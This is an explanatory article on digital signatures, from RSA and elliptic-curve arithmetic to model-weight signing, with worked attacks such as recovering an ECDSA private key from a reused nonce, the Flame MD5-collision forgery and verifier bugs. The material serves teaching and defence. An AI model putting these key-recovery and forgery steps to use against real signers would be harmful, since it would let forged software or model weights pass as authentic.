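# Digital Signatures as Proof of Origin for AI Models, Software and International Agreements

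## What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is a value computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. Diffie and Hellman first set out the idea in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). Two years later, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published a practical method, now known as RSA after their initials, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*.

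An engineer who downloads an AI model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) from a public website needs to know that the files are the ones the developer released. A laptop that downloads a software update overnight has to verify the same thing about the update, with no person present to notice anything odd. A foreign ministry that receives the final text of a treaty by email needs to know that it is exactly the text the other government approved. (A signature's effect on the treaty's legal status is a separate matter.) Inspecting the file doesn't help much in any of these cases, because an altered weight looks like any other number and a forged email can carry a perfect letterhead.

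### From file to signature

Signing starts with a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of the file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns any file, from a one-page letter to a model of several hundred gigabytes, into 256 bits. Changing a single character produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Because there are more possible files than possible hashes, some files must share a hash, but finding two that do should take more computation than anyone has available.

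Diffie and Hellman already had this step. They proposed shrinking a message of a million bits to about 50 and authenticating only those. They also saw that the shrinking function has to be more than hard to reverse. A forger starts with one message that has the right fingerprint, and must still be unable to find a second. (Fifty bits would be far too few today.)

The signer also needs a key pair. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key checks them, and the signer publishes it. The two are mathematically related, but working out the private key from the public one should again be infeasible. With these in hand, the procedure runs as follows:

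1. The signer computes the hash of the file.
2. The signer combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature, which the signer publishes with the file.
3. The recipient computes the hash of the file that actually arrived.
4. The recipient runs a verification algorithm on that hash, the signature and the signer's public key. The answer is "valid" or "invalid".

An AI model usually consists of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a manifest, a list of all the files with the hash of each. If somebody alters a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if they also change the manifest to match, the signature check fails.

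### A worked example with small numbers

RSA works with remainders. The expression "a mod n" means the remainder when n divides a, so 17 mod 5 is 2.

To make a key pair, the signer picks two prime numbers, here 61 and 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233. The signer then picks two exponents, e and d, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120. The pair e = 17 and d = 2753 works, since 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. The public key is n and e, and the private key is d. By a theorem of Fermat and Euler, raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, mod n, gives back the original number.

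Say the hash of the file is 2790. The signer computes 2790^2753 mod 3233, which is 65, and that is the signature. The recipient raises 65 to the 17th power, which takes four squarings and one multiplication:

- 65^2 mod 3233 = 992
- 65^4 mod 3233 = 992^2 mod 3233 = 1232
- 65^8 mod 3233 = 1232^2 mod 3233 = 1547
- 65^16 mod 3233 = 1547^2 mod 3233 = 789
- 65^17 mod 3233 = 789 × 65 mod 3233 = 2790

The recipient's own hash of the file is also 2790, so the signature is valid.

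Suppose somebody alters the file in transit, so that its hash becomes 2791, but leaves the signature unchanged. The recipient again gets 2790 from the signature, sees that it doesn't match 2791 and rejects the file. The correct signature for 2791 is 768, but the straightforward way to find it requires d.

Numbers this small make the scheme insecure, because anyone can factor 3233 into 61 and 53 and recompute d. A forger could also try a few thousand variants of a malicious file until one had the hash 2790. Rivest and colleagues recommended primes of 100 digits each, and RSA keys today typically have an n of 2,048 to 4,096 bits, or roughly 600 to 1,200 digits. Other signature algorithms, including the elliptic-curve ones, use different arithmetic, but the signer still uses the private key to sign, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

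### What counts as a forgery

Even with large primes, the arithmetic alone doesn't prevent forgery. Without the private key, a forger can choose a signature first, say 2, and apply the public key to find the number it signs, which is 2^17 mod 3233 = 1752. Multiplying two valid signatures also produces a third. Since 65 signs 2790 and 2 signs 1752, their product 130 signs 2790 × 1752 mod 3233, which is 3017. Hashing prevents these forgeries in practice. A forger with a signature on 1752 would need a file whose hash is 1752, and a good hash function gives no way to work back to one.

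Early papers were vague about whether a signature scheme is "broken" if an attacker can sign only random numbers. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) resolved this by separating what the attacker can see from what the attacker achieves. The weakest attacker has only the public key, while the strongest can ask the real signer to sign messages of the attacker's choice, choosing each one after seeing the previous signatures. Such requests are realistic because a notary public, for example, signs more or less whatever people bring in. In the worst outcome for the signer, the attacker obtains the private key; in the mildest, the attacker produces a valid signature on one new message, which may be gibberish.

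The standard security goal, called unforgeability, is that an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of their choice still cannot sign any new message, except with negligible probability. This definition assumes the strongest kind of attack and counts even one forged signature as a break.

Schemes that met weaker security goals had already been broken. In a scheme that Michael Rabin proposed in 1979, a signature is a square root of the message mod n. Forging a signature on a given message is provably as hard as factoring n if the attacker sees only signatures on messages that other people chose. But an attacker who picks a random x and asks for a signature on x^2 gets back some square root y, and half the time the greatest common divisor of x + y and n is one of the secret prime factors of n, so a couple of requests are usually enough to find the key. In a scheme by Ong, Schnorr and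 Shamir, recovering the private key was provably as hard as factoring, even for an attacker who could choose messages, but John Pollard found a way to forge signatures on any message without recovering the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that someone who passes round a copy of an authentic signed document has forged nothing. So a file with a valid signature may still be old, or the signer may have replaced it with a better one. Rivest and colleagues faced this problem with electronic cheques, which a payee could copy and cash twice. They put a unique number in each cheque so that the bank would honour only the first copy.

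### Checksums, shared secrets and electronic signatures

Many download pages list a checksum, usually a plain hash, beside the file. It catches incomplete or corrupted downloads but protects much less against an attacker. Anyone can compute a hash for any file without a key, and an attacker who can replace the file on the server can usually replace the checksum too. A checksum helps against tampering only if the recipient gets it by a route the attacker does not control, and the recipient needs a new one for every file. With signatures, the recipient has to obtain the right public key only once and can then check every later release from the same signer.

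A message authentication code uses a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation to check it. This keeps outsiders from injecting messages, but it cannot settle a dispute between the two parties, since either could have produced the code. Diffie and Hellman gave the example of a stockbroker who forges a client's orders to cover unauthorised trades, or a client who disowns a real order after losing money on it. With a digital signature, as Rivest and colleagues explain, the recipient can prove to a judge that the message came from the sender and that the recipient did not write it. Two ministries with a shared key could trust each other's messages but could not prove to another government who wrote them. Message authentication codes do not work for publicly released model weights because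 the developer would have to give the key to everyone who downloads the model, and any of them could then forge a release.

"Electronic signature" is a legal term that is broader than "digital signature". It covers any electronic mark of assent, such as a typed name at the end of an email, a ticked box or a signature scrawled on a courier's tablet. Its legal effect depends on whether the person meant to agree to something, and witnesses or correspondence can be evidence of that as much as the mark itself. A typed name offers no mathematical protection, because anyone can type it or edit the text above it. A digital signature can serve as an electronic signature when a person uses it to assent, but many digital signatures have nothing to do with assent, such as those a server adds to software updates.

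### From "valid" to "they meant to release this"

The engineer does not really care about remainders mod n. The engineer wants to conclude that a particular organisation meant to release these particular files. Getting there from a successful check takes five steps, and each rests on an assumption:

1. The program reports "valid". If it really carried out the check, on the same files the machine will use, then the file, the signature and the public key match.
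2. If the algorithm is sound, somebody with the private key made that signature.
3. If the private key is still secret, that somebody was the key's owner.
4. If the recipient has identified the owner correctly, the owner is the organisation named on the release.
5. If the signer knew what they were signing, the organisation meant to release this file.

Simple mistakes can undermine the check itself. A program may verify the signature on a manifest but never recompute the hashes of the files listed there, or it may log a failure and carry on. It may also accept a valid signature from anyone. In Maruseac and colleagues' examples of signatures tied to a login identity, the person verifying a model must state which identity they expect. Without that, a valid signature from an impostor would also pass.

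Soundness is an assumption even for schemes with a security proof. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that forging signatures in their scheme is as hard as factoring, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) makes the same point about public-key cryptography generally. This is a current concern because Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms.

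Anyone who steals a private key can produce signatures that pass verification exactly as the owner's do. Credentials do leak, and *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) cites the discovery of 1,681 exposed access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Those tokens could have let a stranger upload a malicious model from someone else's account. Because they were not signing keys, checking for the owner's signature would expose such an upload, unless the signing key had leaked too.

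The difficulty of identifying a key's owner was known from the start. Rivest and colleagues imagined a public directory of keys and noticed that an intruder could pose as the directory and hand out their own key. They suggested that the directory sign its answers and that each user learn the directory's key in person on joining. Certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a named party, now serve this purpose, but they do not stop a careless reader from trusting the wrong name. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe attackers on Hugging Face who made their models appear to come from reputable organisations. Such an attacker can produce a valid signature with their own key.

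The last assumption has the least to do with the mathematics. People sign the file that a screen or script presents to them, and they may not know what it contains. Meiklejohn and colleagues note press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model. If the company had signed such a model before anyone noticed the interference, the first four steps would all have held, but the conclusion would still have been wrong. The same would be true if an official signed a treaty text after someone had secretly swapped a page. A signer who knows exactly what the file contains may also lie about it. Publishers on model-sharing sites write their own descriptions of how they built a model, and a signature on a description is valid even if the description is false.

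Rivest and colleagues wrote that a signer could not later deny a signature, since nobody else could have made it. That holds only if the key stayed secret. A developer who regrets a release can claim that someone stole the key, and a ministry can claim that its official saw a different text on the screen. The signature verifies whether or not these claims are true, so anyone judging them needs other evidence, such as records of who had access to the key and what the signing system displayed.

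## How common signature algorithms work and how mistakes break them

Most signed software uses RSA or one of two elliptic-curve algorithms, ECDSA and Ed25519. NIST's *FIPS 186-5*, the US federal standard for digital signatures since February 2023, approves all three. RSA is common in signed Windows programs and Linux packages. Sigstore, a free signing service that the OpenSSF model-signing tools use by default, creates ECDSA keys on the P-256 curve. The OpenBSD operating system signs its releases with Ed25519, and many programmers use it to sign changes to their code. Elliptic-curve signatures are smaller than RSA signatures. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, compared with 256 for one made with a 2,048-bit RSA key.

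### Elliptic-curve keys

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2. In cryptography the coordinates are whole numbers and the arithmetic is mod a large prime, but this example uses 17. The point (5, 1) is on this curve because 5^3 + 2×5 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, and 1^2 is also 1.

A fixed rule for "adding" two points always gives another point on the curve. Adding (5, 1) to itself gives (6, 3), adding (5, 1) again gives (10, 6), and so on through 18 different points. The 19th step reaches a neutral point that behaves like zero, and then the cycle starts again.

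Everyone who uses a curve agrees on a base point G and the length n of its cycle. Here, G is (5, 1) and n is 19. The private key is a secret number d between 1 and n − 1. The public key is the point Q = d·G, meaning d copies of G added together. If d is 7, then Q is (0, 6).

With n = 19, anyone can find d by counting, but on P-256, n is close to 2^256. The signer can still compute Q in a few hundred additions by repeated doubling (2·G, 4·G, 8·G and so on). An outsider has to search for the d that produces Q. In the general attack John Pollard published in 1978, the attacker computes a·G + b·Q for many known values of a and b until two combinations land on the same point. The two pairs of values then reveal d. A match becomes likely after about √n tries, or 2^128 on P-256, just as a shared birthday becomes likely among 23 people. A billion computers, each trying a trillion points a second,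 would need about ten billion years. That figure assumes that nobody has a better attack, and *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) links a recent warning from the US National Security Agency to new discoveries about elliptic curves.

### ECDSA

Let z be the hash of the file, read as a number. Division mod n means multiplying by an inverse, so dividing by 5 mod 19 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 5 × 4 = 20 leaves a remainder of 1. The signer then proceeds as follows:

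1. Pick a fresh secret number k between 1 and n − 1, called the nonce (short for "number used once").
2. Compute the point R = k·G and let r be its x-coordinate, mod n.
3. Compute s = (z + r·d) / k mod n. The signature is the pair (r, s).

The verifier computes u = z/s and v = r/s, both mod n, and then the point u·G + v·Q. The signature is valid if the x-coordinate of that point, mod n, equals r. This works because Q = d·G, so the point equals ((z + r·d)/s)·G. Since (z + r·d)/s = k, the verifier recovers R = k·G without learning k or d.

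Suppose the private key is 7, the hash is 15 and the signer picks k = 5. Then R = 5·G = (9, 16), so r = 9, and s = (15 + 63)/5 mod 19 = 8. The verifier computes u = 9 and v = 13, adds 9·G = (7, 6) to 13·Q = (3, 16), and obtains (9, 16). Its x-coordinate equals r, so the signature is valid.

### Ed25519

*Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies Ed25519, which uses a different curve. The curve's base point B has a cycle of length L, a prime slightly above 2^252. The private key is 32 random bytes. The signer hashes them with SHA-512 and splits the result in half. The signer then sets some bits of one half to fixed values to get a secret number a, and computes the public key A = a·B. The other half is a secret prefix for making nonces.

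To sign a message M, the signer computes:

- k, the hash of the prefix and M, and the point R = k·B
- h, the hash of R, A and M
- S = k + h·a mod L

The signature consists of R and S. The verifier recomputes h and checks that S·B = R + h·A. The two sides are equal for a genuine signature because S·B is k·B + h·a·B. Signing requires no random number, which protects Ed25519 from the best-known way of exposing an ECDSA private key.

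### When a nonce repeats

Suppose an ECDSA signer uses the same k for two files with hashes z1 and z2. Both signatures then have the same r, so anyone who compares them will notice. Their second parts are:

- s1 = (z1 + r·d) / k
- s2 = (z2 + r·d) / k

Subtracting the second from the first removes the private key and leaves s1 − s2 = (z1 − z2)/k. Therefore, mod n:

- k = (z1 − z2) / (s1 − s2)
- d = (s1·k − z1) / r

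In the small example, the signature on hash 15 was (9, 8). If the signer uses k = 5 again for a file with hash 5, the signature is (9, 6). An attacker can then compute k = (15 − 5)/(8 − 6) = 5 and the private key d = (8×5 − 15)/9 = 25/9 mod 19, and use the key to sign anything. Here d is 7, since 9 × 7 = 63 and both 63 and 25 leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 19.

Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, which relied on ECDSA signatures to recognise Sony's software. bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) presented the attack in *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk at a hacker conference in Berlin on 29 December 2010. Sony had encrypted its program files, so the team first needed decryption keys. They got these through a bug in one of the small programs that start the console. The program copied a list into memory and took the length of the copy from the list itself, so an overlong list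 could overwrite the program's code.

The rest of the attack used the algebra above. Grieu explained in a newsgroup discussion of the talk that Sony had used the same secret number in several signatures. Another participant quoted an observation that each signing key seemed to have its own fixed number. For contrast, bushing and colleagues showed the code that signed their own software, which read 30 fresh random bytes for every signature.

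The hacker GeoHot published the console's root key four days after the talk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011), which let anyone sign code as Sony. Sony could not simply switch to a new key because, according to bushing and colleagues, the first stages of the console's start-up software cannot be updated.

Bad random number generators can cause nonces to repeat even when the signing code is correct. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA*, a survey of certificates from Cisco firewalls by ANSSI (the French cybersecurity agency) and CryptoExperts, found about 82,000 duplicate nonces among some 313,000 ECDSA certificates. Two signatures made with the same key and nonce expose the key at once. If two different keys share a nonce, neither is exposed at first, but anyone who learns one key can work out the nonce and then the other key. ANSSI and CryptoExperts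 recovered keys in rounds, using the keys they had already found to work out others.

Ed25519's fixed rule for nonces removes this danger. A new message gives a new k, and signing the same message twice produces the same signature. Deterministic ECDSA takes the same approach, and NIST suggests it for devices without a good source of randomness.

The rule has its own weakness, because k depends on the message but not on the public key, while h depends on both. *Double Public Key Signing Function Oracle Attack on EdDSA Software Implementations* (Grierson, Chalkias and colleagues, 2023) describes signing functions that let the caller supply the public key. An attacker who can call such a function requests two signatures on the same message, the second with a wrong public key. The nonce stays the same while h changes, so the attacker can compute a = (S1 − S2)/(h1 − h2). A function that derives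 the public key itself is immune to this attack. NIST also warns that attackers with physical access may extract keys by disturbing a device during the calculation or measuring it from outside. A draft from the IRTF, the Internet Research Task Force, proposes "hedged" signatures, which mix some randomness back into the nonce.

### A signature is only as good as its hash

If two files have the same hash, an ordinary signature on one is also valid for the other. NIST therefore rates an ECDSA signature as no stronger than the weaker of its curve and its hash function. SHA-256 suits P-256 because finding two files with the same 256-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts, which is roughly the work needed to break the curve.

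To exploit a collision, an attacker prepares a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, and gets the signer to sign the harmless one. The signature is then valid for the malicious file too. Matching the hash of a file that somebody else wrote is much harder, so a collision does not let the attacker imitate an arbitrary signed file.

Stevens, in *Counter-cryptanalysis*, dates the first break of the hash function MD5 to 2004. Later, Stevens and colleagues found a way to start from two files with different beginnings and append computed blocks until the hashes matched. In 2008 they used this "chosen-prefix" collision to create a fake certificate authority. Microsoft had been moving new signatures away from MD5 but overlooked a licensing service. That gave an opening to the makers of Flame, an elaborate piece of malware discovered in May 2012, mostly in Iran. The attack went as follows:

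1. Companies that ran Terminal Server, a remote-desktop product, received certificates from Microsoft automatically. Microsoft (2012) found that these certificates, which it intended only for licence servers, could also sign code as Microsoft. On versions of Windows before Vista, an attacker needed no collision at all.
2. Newer versions rejected the certificates. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) traces this to an entry marked "critical" that Windows did not understand, which obliged it to refuse the certificate. The attackers needed a certificate without that entry but with a valid Microsoft signature.
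3. To prepare a collision, they had to predict every byte that Microsoft would sign, including the serial number. According to the slides *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, this number combined a running count with the milliseconds since the server had started. The attackers could request certificates to learn the current values, but their final request had to land in the right millisecond, which probably took many attempts.
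4. They built a harmless certificate and a malicious one with the same MD5 hash. In the malicious one, the computed blocks and the unwanted critical entry sat inside an obsolete field that Windows ignored.
5. Microsoft's server signed the harmless certificate, and the attackers copied the signature to the malicious one.
6. They signed Flame with the matching private key. An infected computer then intercepted its neighbours' requests to Windows Update and offered them Flame as a security patch.

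Investigators had only the malicious certificate, but Stevens's detection program found traces of a collision in it within 0.03 seconds. The attackers had used an unpublished variant of the method. Stevens estimates that this variant required at least 2^44.3 (about 22 trillion) MD5 computations, compared with around 2^64 for trial and error.

Microsoft responded by invalidating all the licensing certificates, past and present. The replacements could not sign code and came from a separate root that Windows computers did not trust. SecurityWeek reported that Windows Update would accept updates to its own software only if they were signed under a new certificate reserved for that purpose. In August 2013, Microsoft (2013) released an update restricting MD5 certificates issued under the roots in its certificate programme. The new licensing certificates used SHA-1, for which researchers produced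 a collision in 2017.

Retiring a hash function takes this long partly because old signatures remain in circulation. Stevens points out that a verifier cannot tell whether an MD5 signature that appears old is a recent forgery.

Ed25519 offers some protection against hash collisions. The signer hashes the message together with R, a value an attacker cannot predict, so a collision prepared in advance is useless. Josefsson and Liusvaara note that this applies only when the signer processes the message itself, not a hash of it. An AI developer who signs a manifest with Ed25519 therefore still needs a sound hash function for the files it lists.

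### Mistakes in verification

A verifier can also accept a forged signature when the key is safe and the hash is sound. The ECDSA standard requires programs to reject a signature if r or s is zero. A program that skips this check may accept the signature (0, 0) on any file, under any key. If its division routine returns 0 when dividing by zero, then u and v are both 0, and the sum is the neutral point. If the program also stores that point's x-coordinate as 0, the coordinate matches r and the signature passes. Java versions 15 to 18 accepted such signatures until a fix in April 2022.

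Josefsson and Liusvaara's sample code, which they warn against using in production, contains a milder mistake. It checks whether a signature is 64 bytes long, but creates the error without raising it, so the program carries on. Anyone can add a zero byte to the end of a valid signature and the code will still accept it. This can cause errors in a system that uses signatures to recognise duplicates, but it doesn't help a forger sign a new file. To prevent the same problem, Ed25519 verifiers must reject any S of L or more, because S + L also satisfies the equation. ECDSA allows a second valid signature by design, so in the small example (9, 11) is as valid as (9, 8).

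Malformed public keys are more dangerous. NIST warns that if a key is not mathematically valid, people other than its owner may be able to sign with it, yet the standard only recommends that ECDSA verifiers check for this. If an Ed25519 verifier accepts the neutral point as the public key A, then h·A is neutral for every message and the verification equation reduces to S·B = R. Anyone can choose an S and compute the matching R, and the resulting signature is valid for every message. A dishonest signer could register such a key, sign one text and later claim to have signed another.

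Ed25519's decoding rules reject any key that does not represent a point on the curve. This stops attackers from substituting a point on a weaker curve, which an ECDSA program might accept if it doesn't check for this. The rules still accept the neutral point, because it is on the curve. Stricter libraries reject it too, along with the seven other points that become neutral when multiplied by 8.

Two correct programs can disagree about whether an Ed25519 signature is valid. Josefsson and Liusvaara allow verifiers to check either S·B = R + h·A or the same equation with both sides multiplied by 8. A key holder can add to R one of the seven nonzero points that become zero when multiplied by 8, then compute h and S. The signature will fail the first check and pass the second. Parties who need the same result must agree beforehand on which equation to use.

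Attacks can also succeed when the program that verifies a signed file and the program that uses it read different data. Android apps come as archives with a signed manifest. Until a fix in 2013, an attacker could add a second file with the same name as an original one, and the verifier would check the original against the manifest while the installer used the other. A stronger signature algorithm would not have helped, because the signature on the manifest was genuine. The remedy is to reject duplicate names and to make the installer use exactly the data that the verifier checked.

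## New mathematical attacks and the move to replacement algorithms

Someone who steals a private key can sign only as its owner, who can announce the theft and switch to a new key. A fast way to compute private keys from public ones would let an attacker sign as anyone who uses the algorithm, and switching to a new key for the same algorithm would not help. The attacker would not have to break into anything, because owners publish their public keys.

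The usual repairs depend on signatures too. Owners introduce new keys through signed certificates and signed updates, and an attacker who can sign as anyone can forge both. Some devices also keep the key that checks their start-up software in read-only memory, so they will accept forged software until somebody replaces the hardware.

Adding a stronger algorithm doesn't solve the problem if the verifier still accepts the weak one. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that signatures don't protect a system while any of the keys it trusts as starting points is vulnerable.

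Signatures have one advantage over encryption. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them after a breakthrough in 2035, but a signature forged in 2035 cannot affect an update that a laptop checked in 2026. This advantage does not extend to documents that people will still need to check decades later, such as treaties.

### What a quantum computer would do to RSA and elliptic curves

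In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA by finding how often a sequence repeats. The RSA key in the first section had n = 3233. The powers of 3 mod 3233 (3, 9, 27 and so on) repeat every 260 steps. Halfway through the cycle, 3^130 mod 3233 is 794. The attacker takes the numbers on either side of 794 and finds the greatest common divisor of each with 3233. For 793 it is 61 and for 795 it is 53, and these are the two secret primes.

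For a 2,048-bit n, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can work on a huge number of powers at once, in a combined state called a superposition. It cannot read them all out, but it can make them interfere so that answers that don't fit the true cycle cancel out. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by only about eight.

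The same idea breaks elliptic-curve signatures. Because Q = d·G, the sum a·G + b·Q stays the same when a increases by d and b decreases by 1. This repeating pattern reveals the private key d.

The estimated size of the quantum computer needed for these attacks has shrunk quickly. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated in 2019 that factoring a 2,048-bit n would take 20 million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, reduced this to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. Google researchers estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes. Elliptic curves are easier for a quantum computer to break because their keys are so short. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, December 2026) still described machines capable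 of such attacks as a future technology.

### November 2026: the lattice papers

NIST published two main replacement standards in August 2024, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy in two dimensions, but the best known methods become impractically slow in hundreds of dimensions. To save space, ML-DSA and ML-KEM use "module" lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that an attacker might exploit.

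On 16 November 2026, Anthropic sent several cryptographers a collection of lattice results that an internal research version of its Claude model had found. The recipients belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members include Dan Boneh, Nadia Heninger and Vadim Lyubashevsky, a co-designer of the scheme that became ML-DSA. Rumours spread for the next two weeks. Martin reports that people on social media falsely claimed RSA was broken. He also reports a post by the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a "very significant" result but noted that it did not concern RSA.

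Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical reasoning. One paper describes a quantum attack on the mathematical problems that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, the attack takes about n^(poly(k)·log n) steps, where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. The number of steps grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had believed possible, so enlarging n would add much less security than expected.

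But the standards fix n at 256 and become stronger by increasing k, which sits in the exponent. CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The older attacks are much cheaper, and those are already out of reach. Anthropic's results include no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and none by quantum computers on lattices without the extra structure. (Other researchers had recently found slightly faster ordinary attacks on structured lattices using OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.)

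There is some disagreement about the long term. Anthropic wrote that its results lower its confidence in structured lattices. NIST (2026) assessed the results and announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but leaves open whether any improvement will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to these standards at the highest security level each application can support, and wants NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics.

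### December 2026: a second, undisclosed discovery

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced, jointly with the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA and the White House's cyber director's office, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms immediately.

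Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, endorsed the guidance that evening. In ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the matter "a big deal" but could not yet give all the details.

At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. Anthropic and OpenAI settled this in their joint statement of 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. The two companies reported them to the US government and are not publishing their methods.

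They have not named the affected algorithms either, but three pieces of evidence point to elliptic curves of about 256 bits, the size of P-256 and Ed25519:

- The NSA told organisations to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Its examples include every elliptic curve other than P-384 and P-521, as well as EdDSA, the family that contains Ed25519.
- Google announced on 3 December that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. In Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the date is 15 March 2027, after which visitors to an affected website will see a full-page warning.
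- Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also announced a move away from P-256. According to *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), a German blog post, Mozilla's cryptographers wrote that nobody had told them what the discoveries were. They assumed a substantial advance using ordinary computers, which might give well-funded states an "immediate but narrow threat" against valuable targets.

Valsorda concludes from the NSA's list that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He notes that the list also names pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of the same size. The NSA's advice on RSA is consistent with this reading, since the agency recommends 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap and tolerates 2,048-bit keys in some older systems. By the usual estimates, RSA-2048 is somewhat easier to break than P-256, so it would be strange for the NSA to accept RSA-2048 and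 flag P-256 if those estimates still held.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that Ed25519's absence from the NSA's list does not mean it is insecure, because the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad type. Matishak and Martin add that the guidance does not call any of the algorithms broken, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway. However, browser makers are rushing to remove P-256, a curve that much of the web uses. A serious weakness in P-256 is the best explanation, though this remains an inference. The case against Ed25519 is weaker, since it rests mainly on its absence from the list and on its curve being similar in size to P-256.

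Wang also suspects that the NSA has known of such a weakness since 2015, when it published an approved list without P-256. This is speculation, as the NSA may just have wanted a larger safety margin.

### What a fall from N/2 to N/3 bits would mean

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the size of their advance. As a purely hypothetical case, suppose that the work of breaking an N-bit curve fell from 2^(N/2) steps to 2^(N/3):

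| Curve | Work at N/2 bits | Work at N/3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 2^128 | about 2^85 |
| P-384 | 2^192 | 2^128 |
| P-521 | about 2^260 | about 2^174 |

This would make breaking a P-256 key about seven trillion times faster. The previous section's billion computers would need about half a day instead of ten billion years. Nobody is known to have that much computing power, and each step of a new attack might take more computation or need a lot of memory. Still, a rich state might be able to carry out such an attack on one particular key, such as the root key of a large certificate authority. P-384 would be as strong as P-256 was thought to be, which would explain why the NSA still accepts it.

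An attack this fast would have to exploit some special property of elliptic curves, because Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that any method that only adds and compares points needs about √n steps.

Nobody has shown that RSA-2048 is broken. The claims on social media in November were false, and no one has since published an attack that works on today's computers. Valsorda thinks RSA could serve only as a stopgap, because attacks improve and quantum computers are still coming.

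### ML-DSA

ML-DSA has the same outline as Ed25519. The signer picks a secret one-time value, commits to it, derives a challenge by hashing the commitment with the message, and answers the challenge using the private key. The difference is that ML-DSA adds small errors and then rounds them away. A toy version with single numbers mod 97 works as follows:

1. The public key contains a random number A = 35 and t = A·s + e. The small numbers s = 2 and e = 1 are secret, and t is 71.
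2. The signer picks a small random y = 5 and computes A·y mod 97 = 78, which rounds to 80.
3. The signer hashes the message together with 80 to get a small challenge c. Say it is 1.
4. The signer computes z = y + c·s = 7. The signature is c and z.
5. The verifier computes A·z − c·t mod 97 = 77, which also rounds to 80. Hashing the message with 80 gives 1 again, so the signature is valid.

The verifier gets 77 instead of 78 because of the secret error e, but both round to the same number. The verifier must also check that z is small. Otherwise, a forger could pick the rounded number first, hash it to get c, and then find a suitable z by division.

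Anyone can break the toy version by trying values of s. In the real scheme, each number becomes a polynomial with 256 coefficients, and A becomes a table of up to 8 by 7 polynomials. Recovering s and e from A and t is then a lattice problem.

If z is close to the edge of its range, it reveals information about s, so the signer discards that attempt and starts again with a new y. Producing a signature takes four or five tries on average.

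### Hash-based signatures

The other replacement schemes need only a hash function. In the simplest version, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, the signer creates two random secrets for each of the 256 bits of the file's hash and publishes the hashes of all 512 secrets as the public key. To sign, the signer reveals one secret from each pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The verifier hashes the revealed secrets and compares the results with the public key. Each key is safe for only one signature, because a second signature reveals more of the secrets, which a forger can combine with those from the first to sign a different file.

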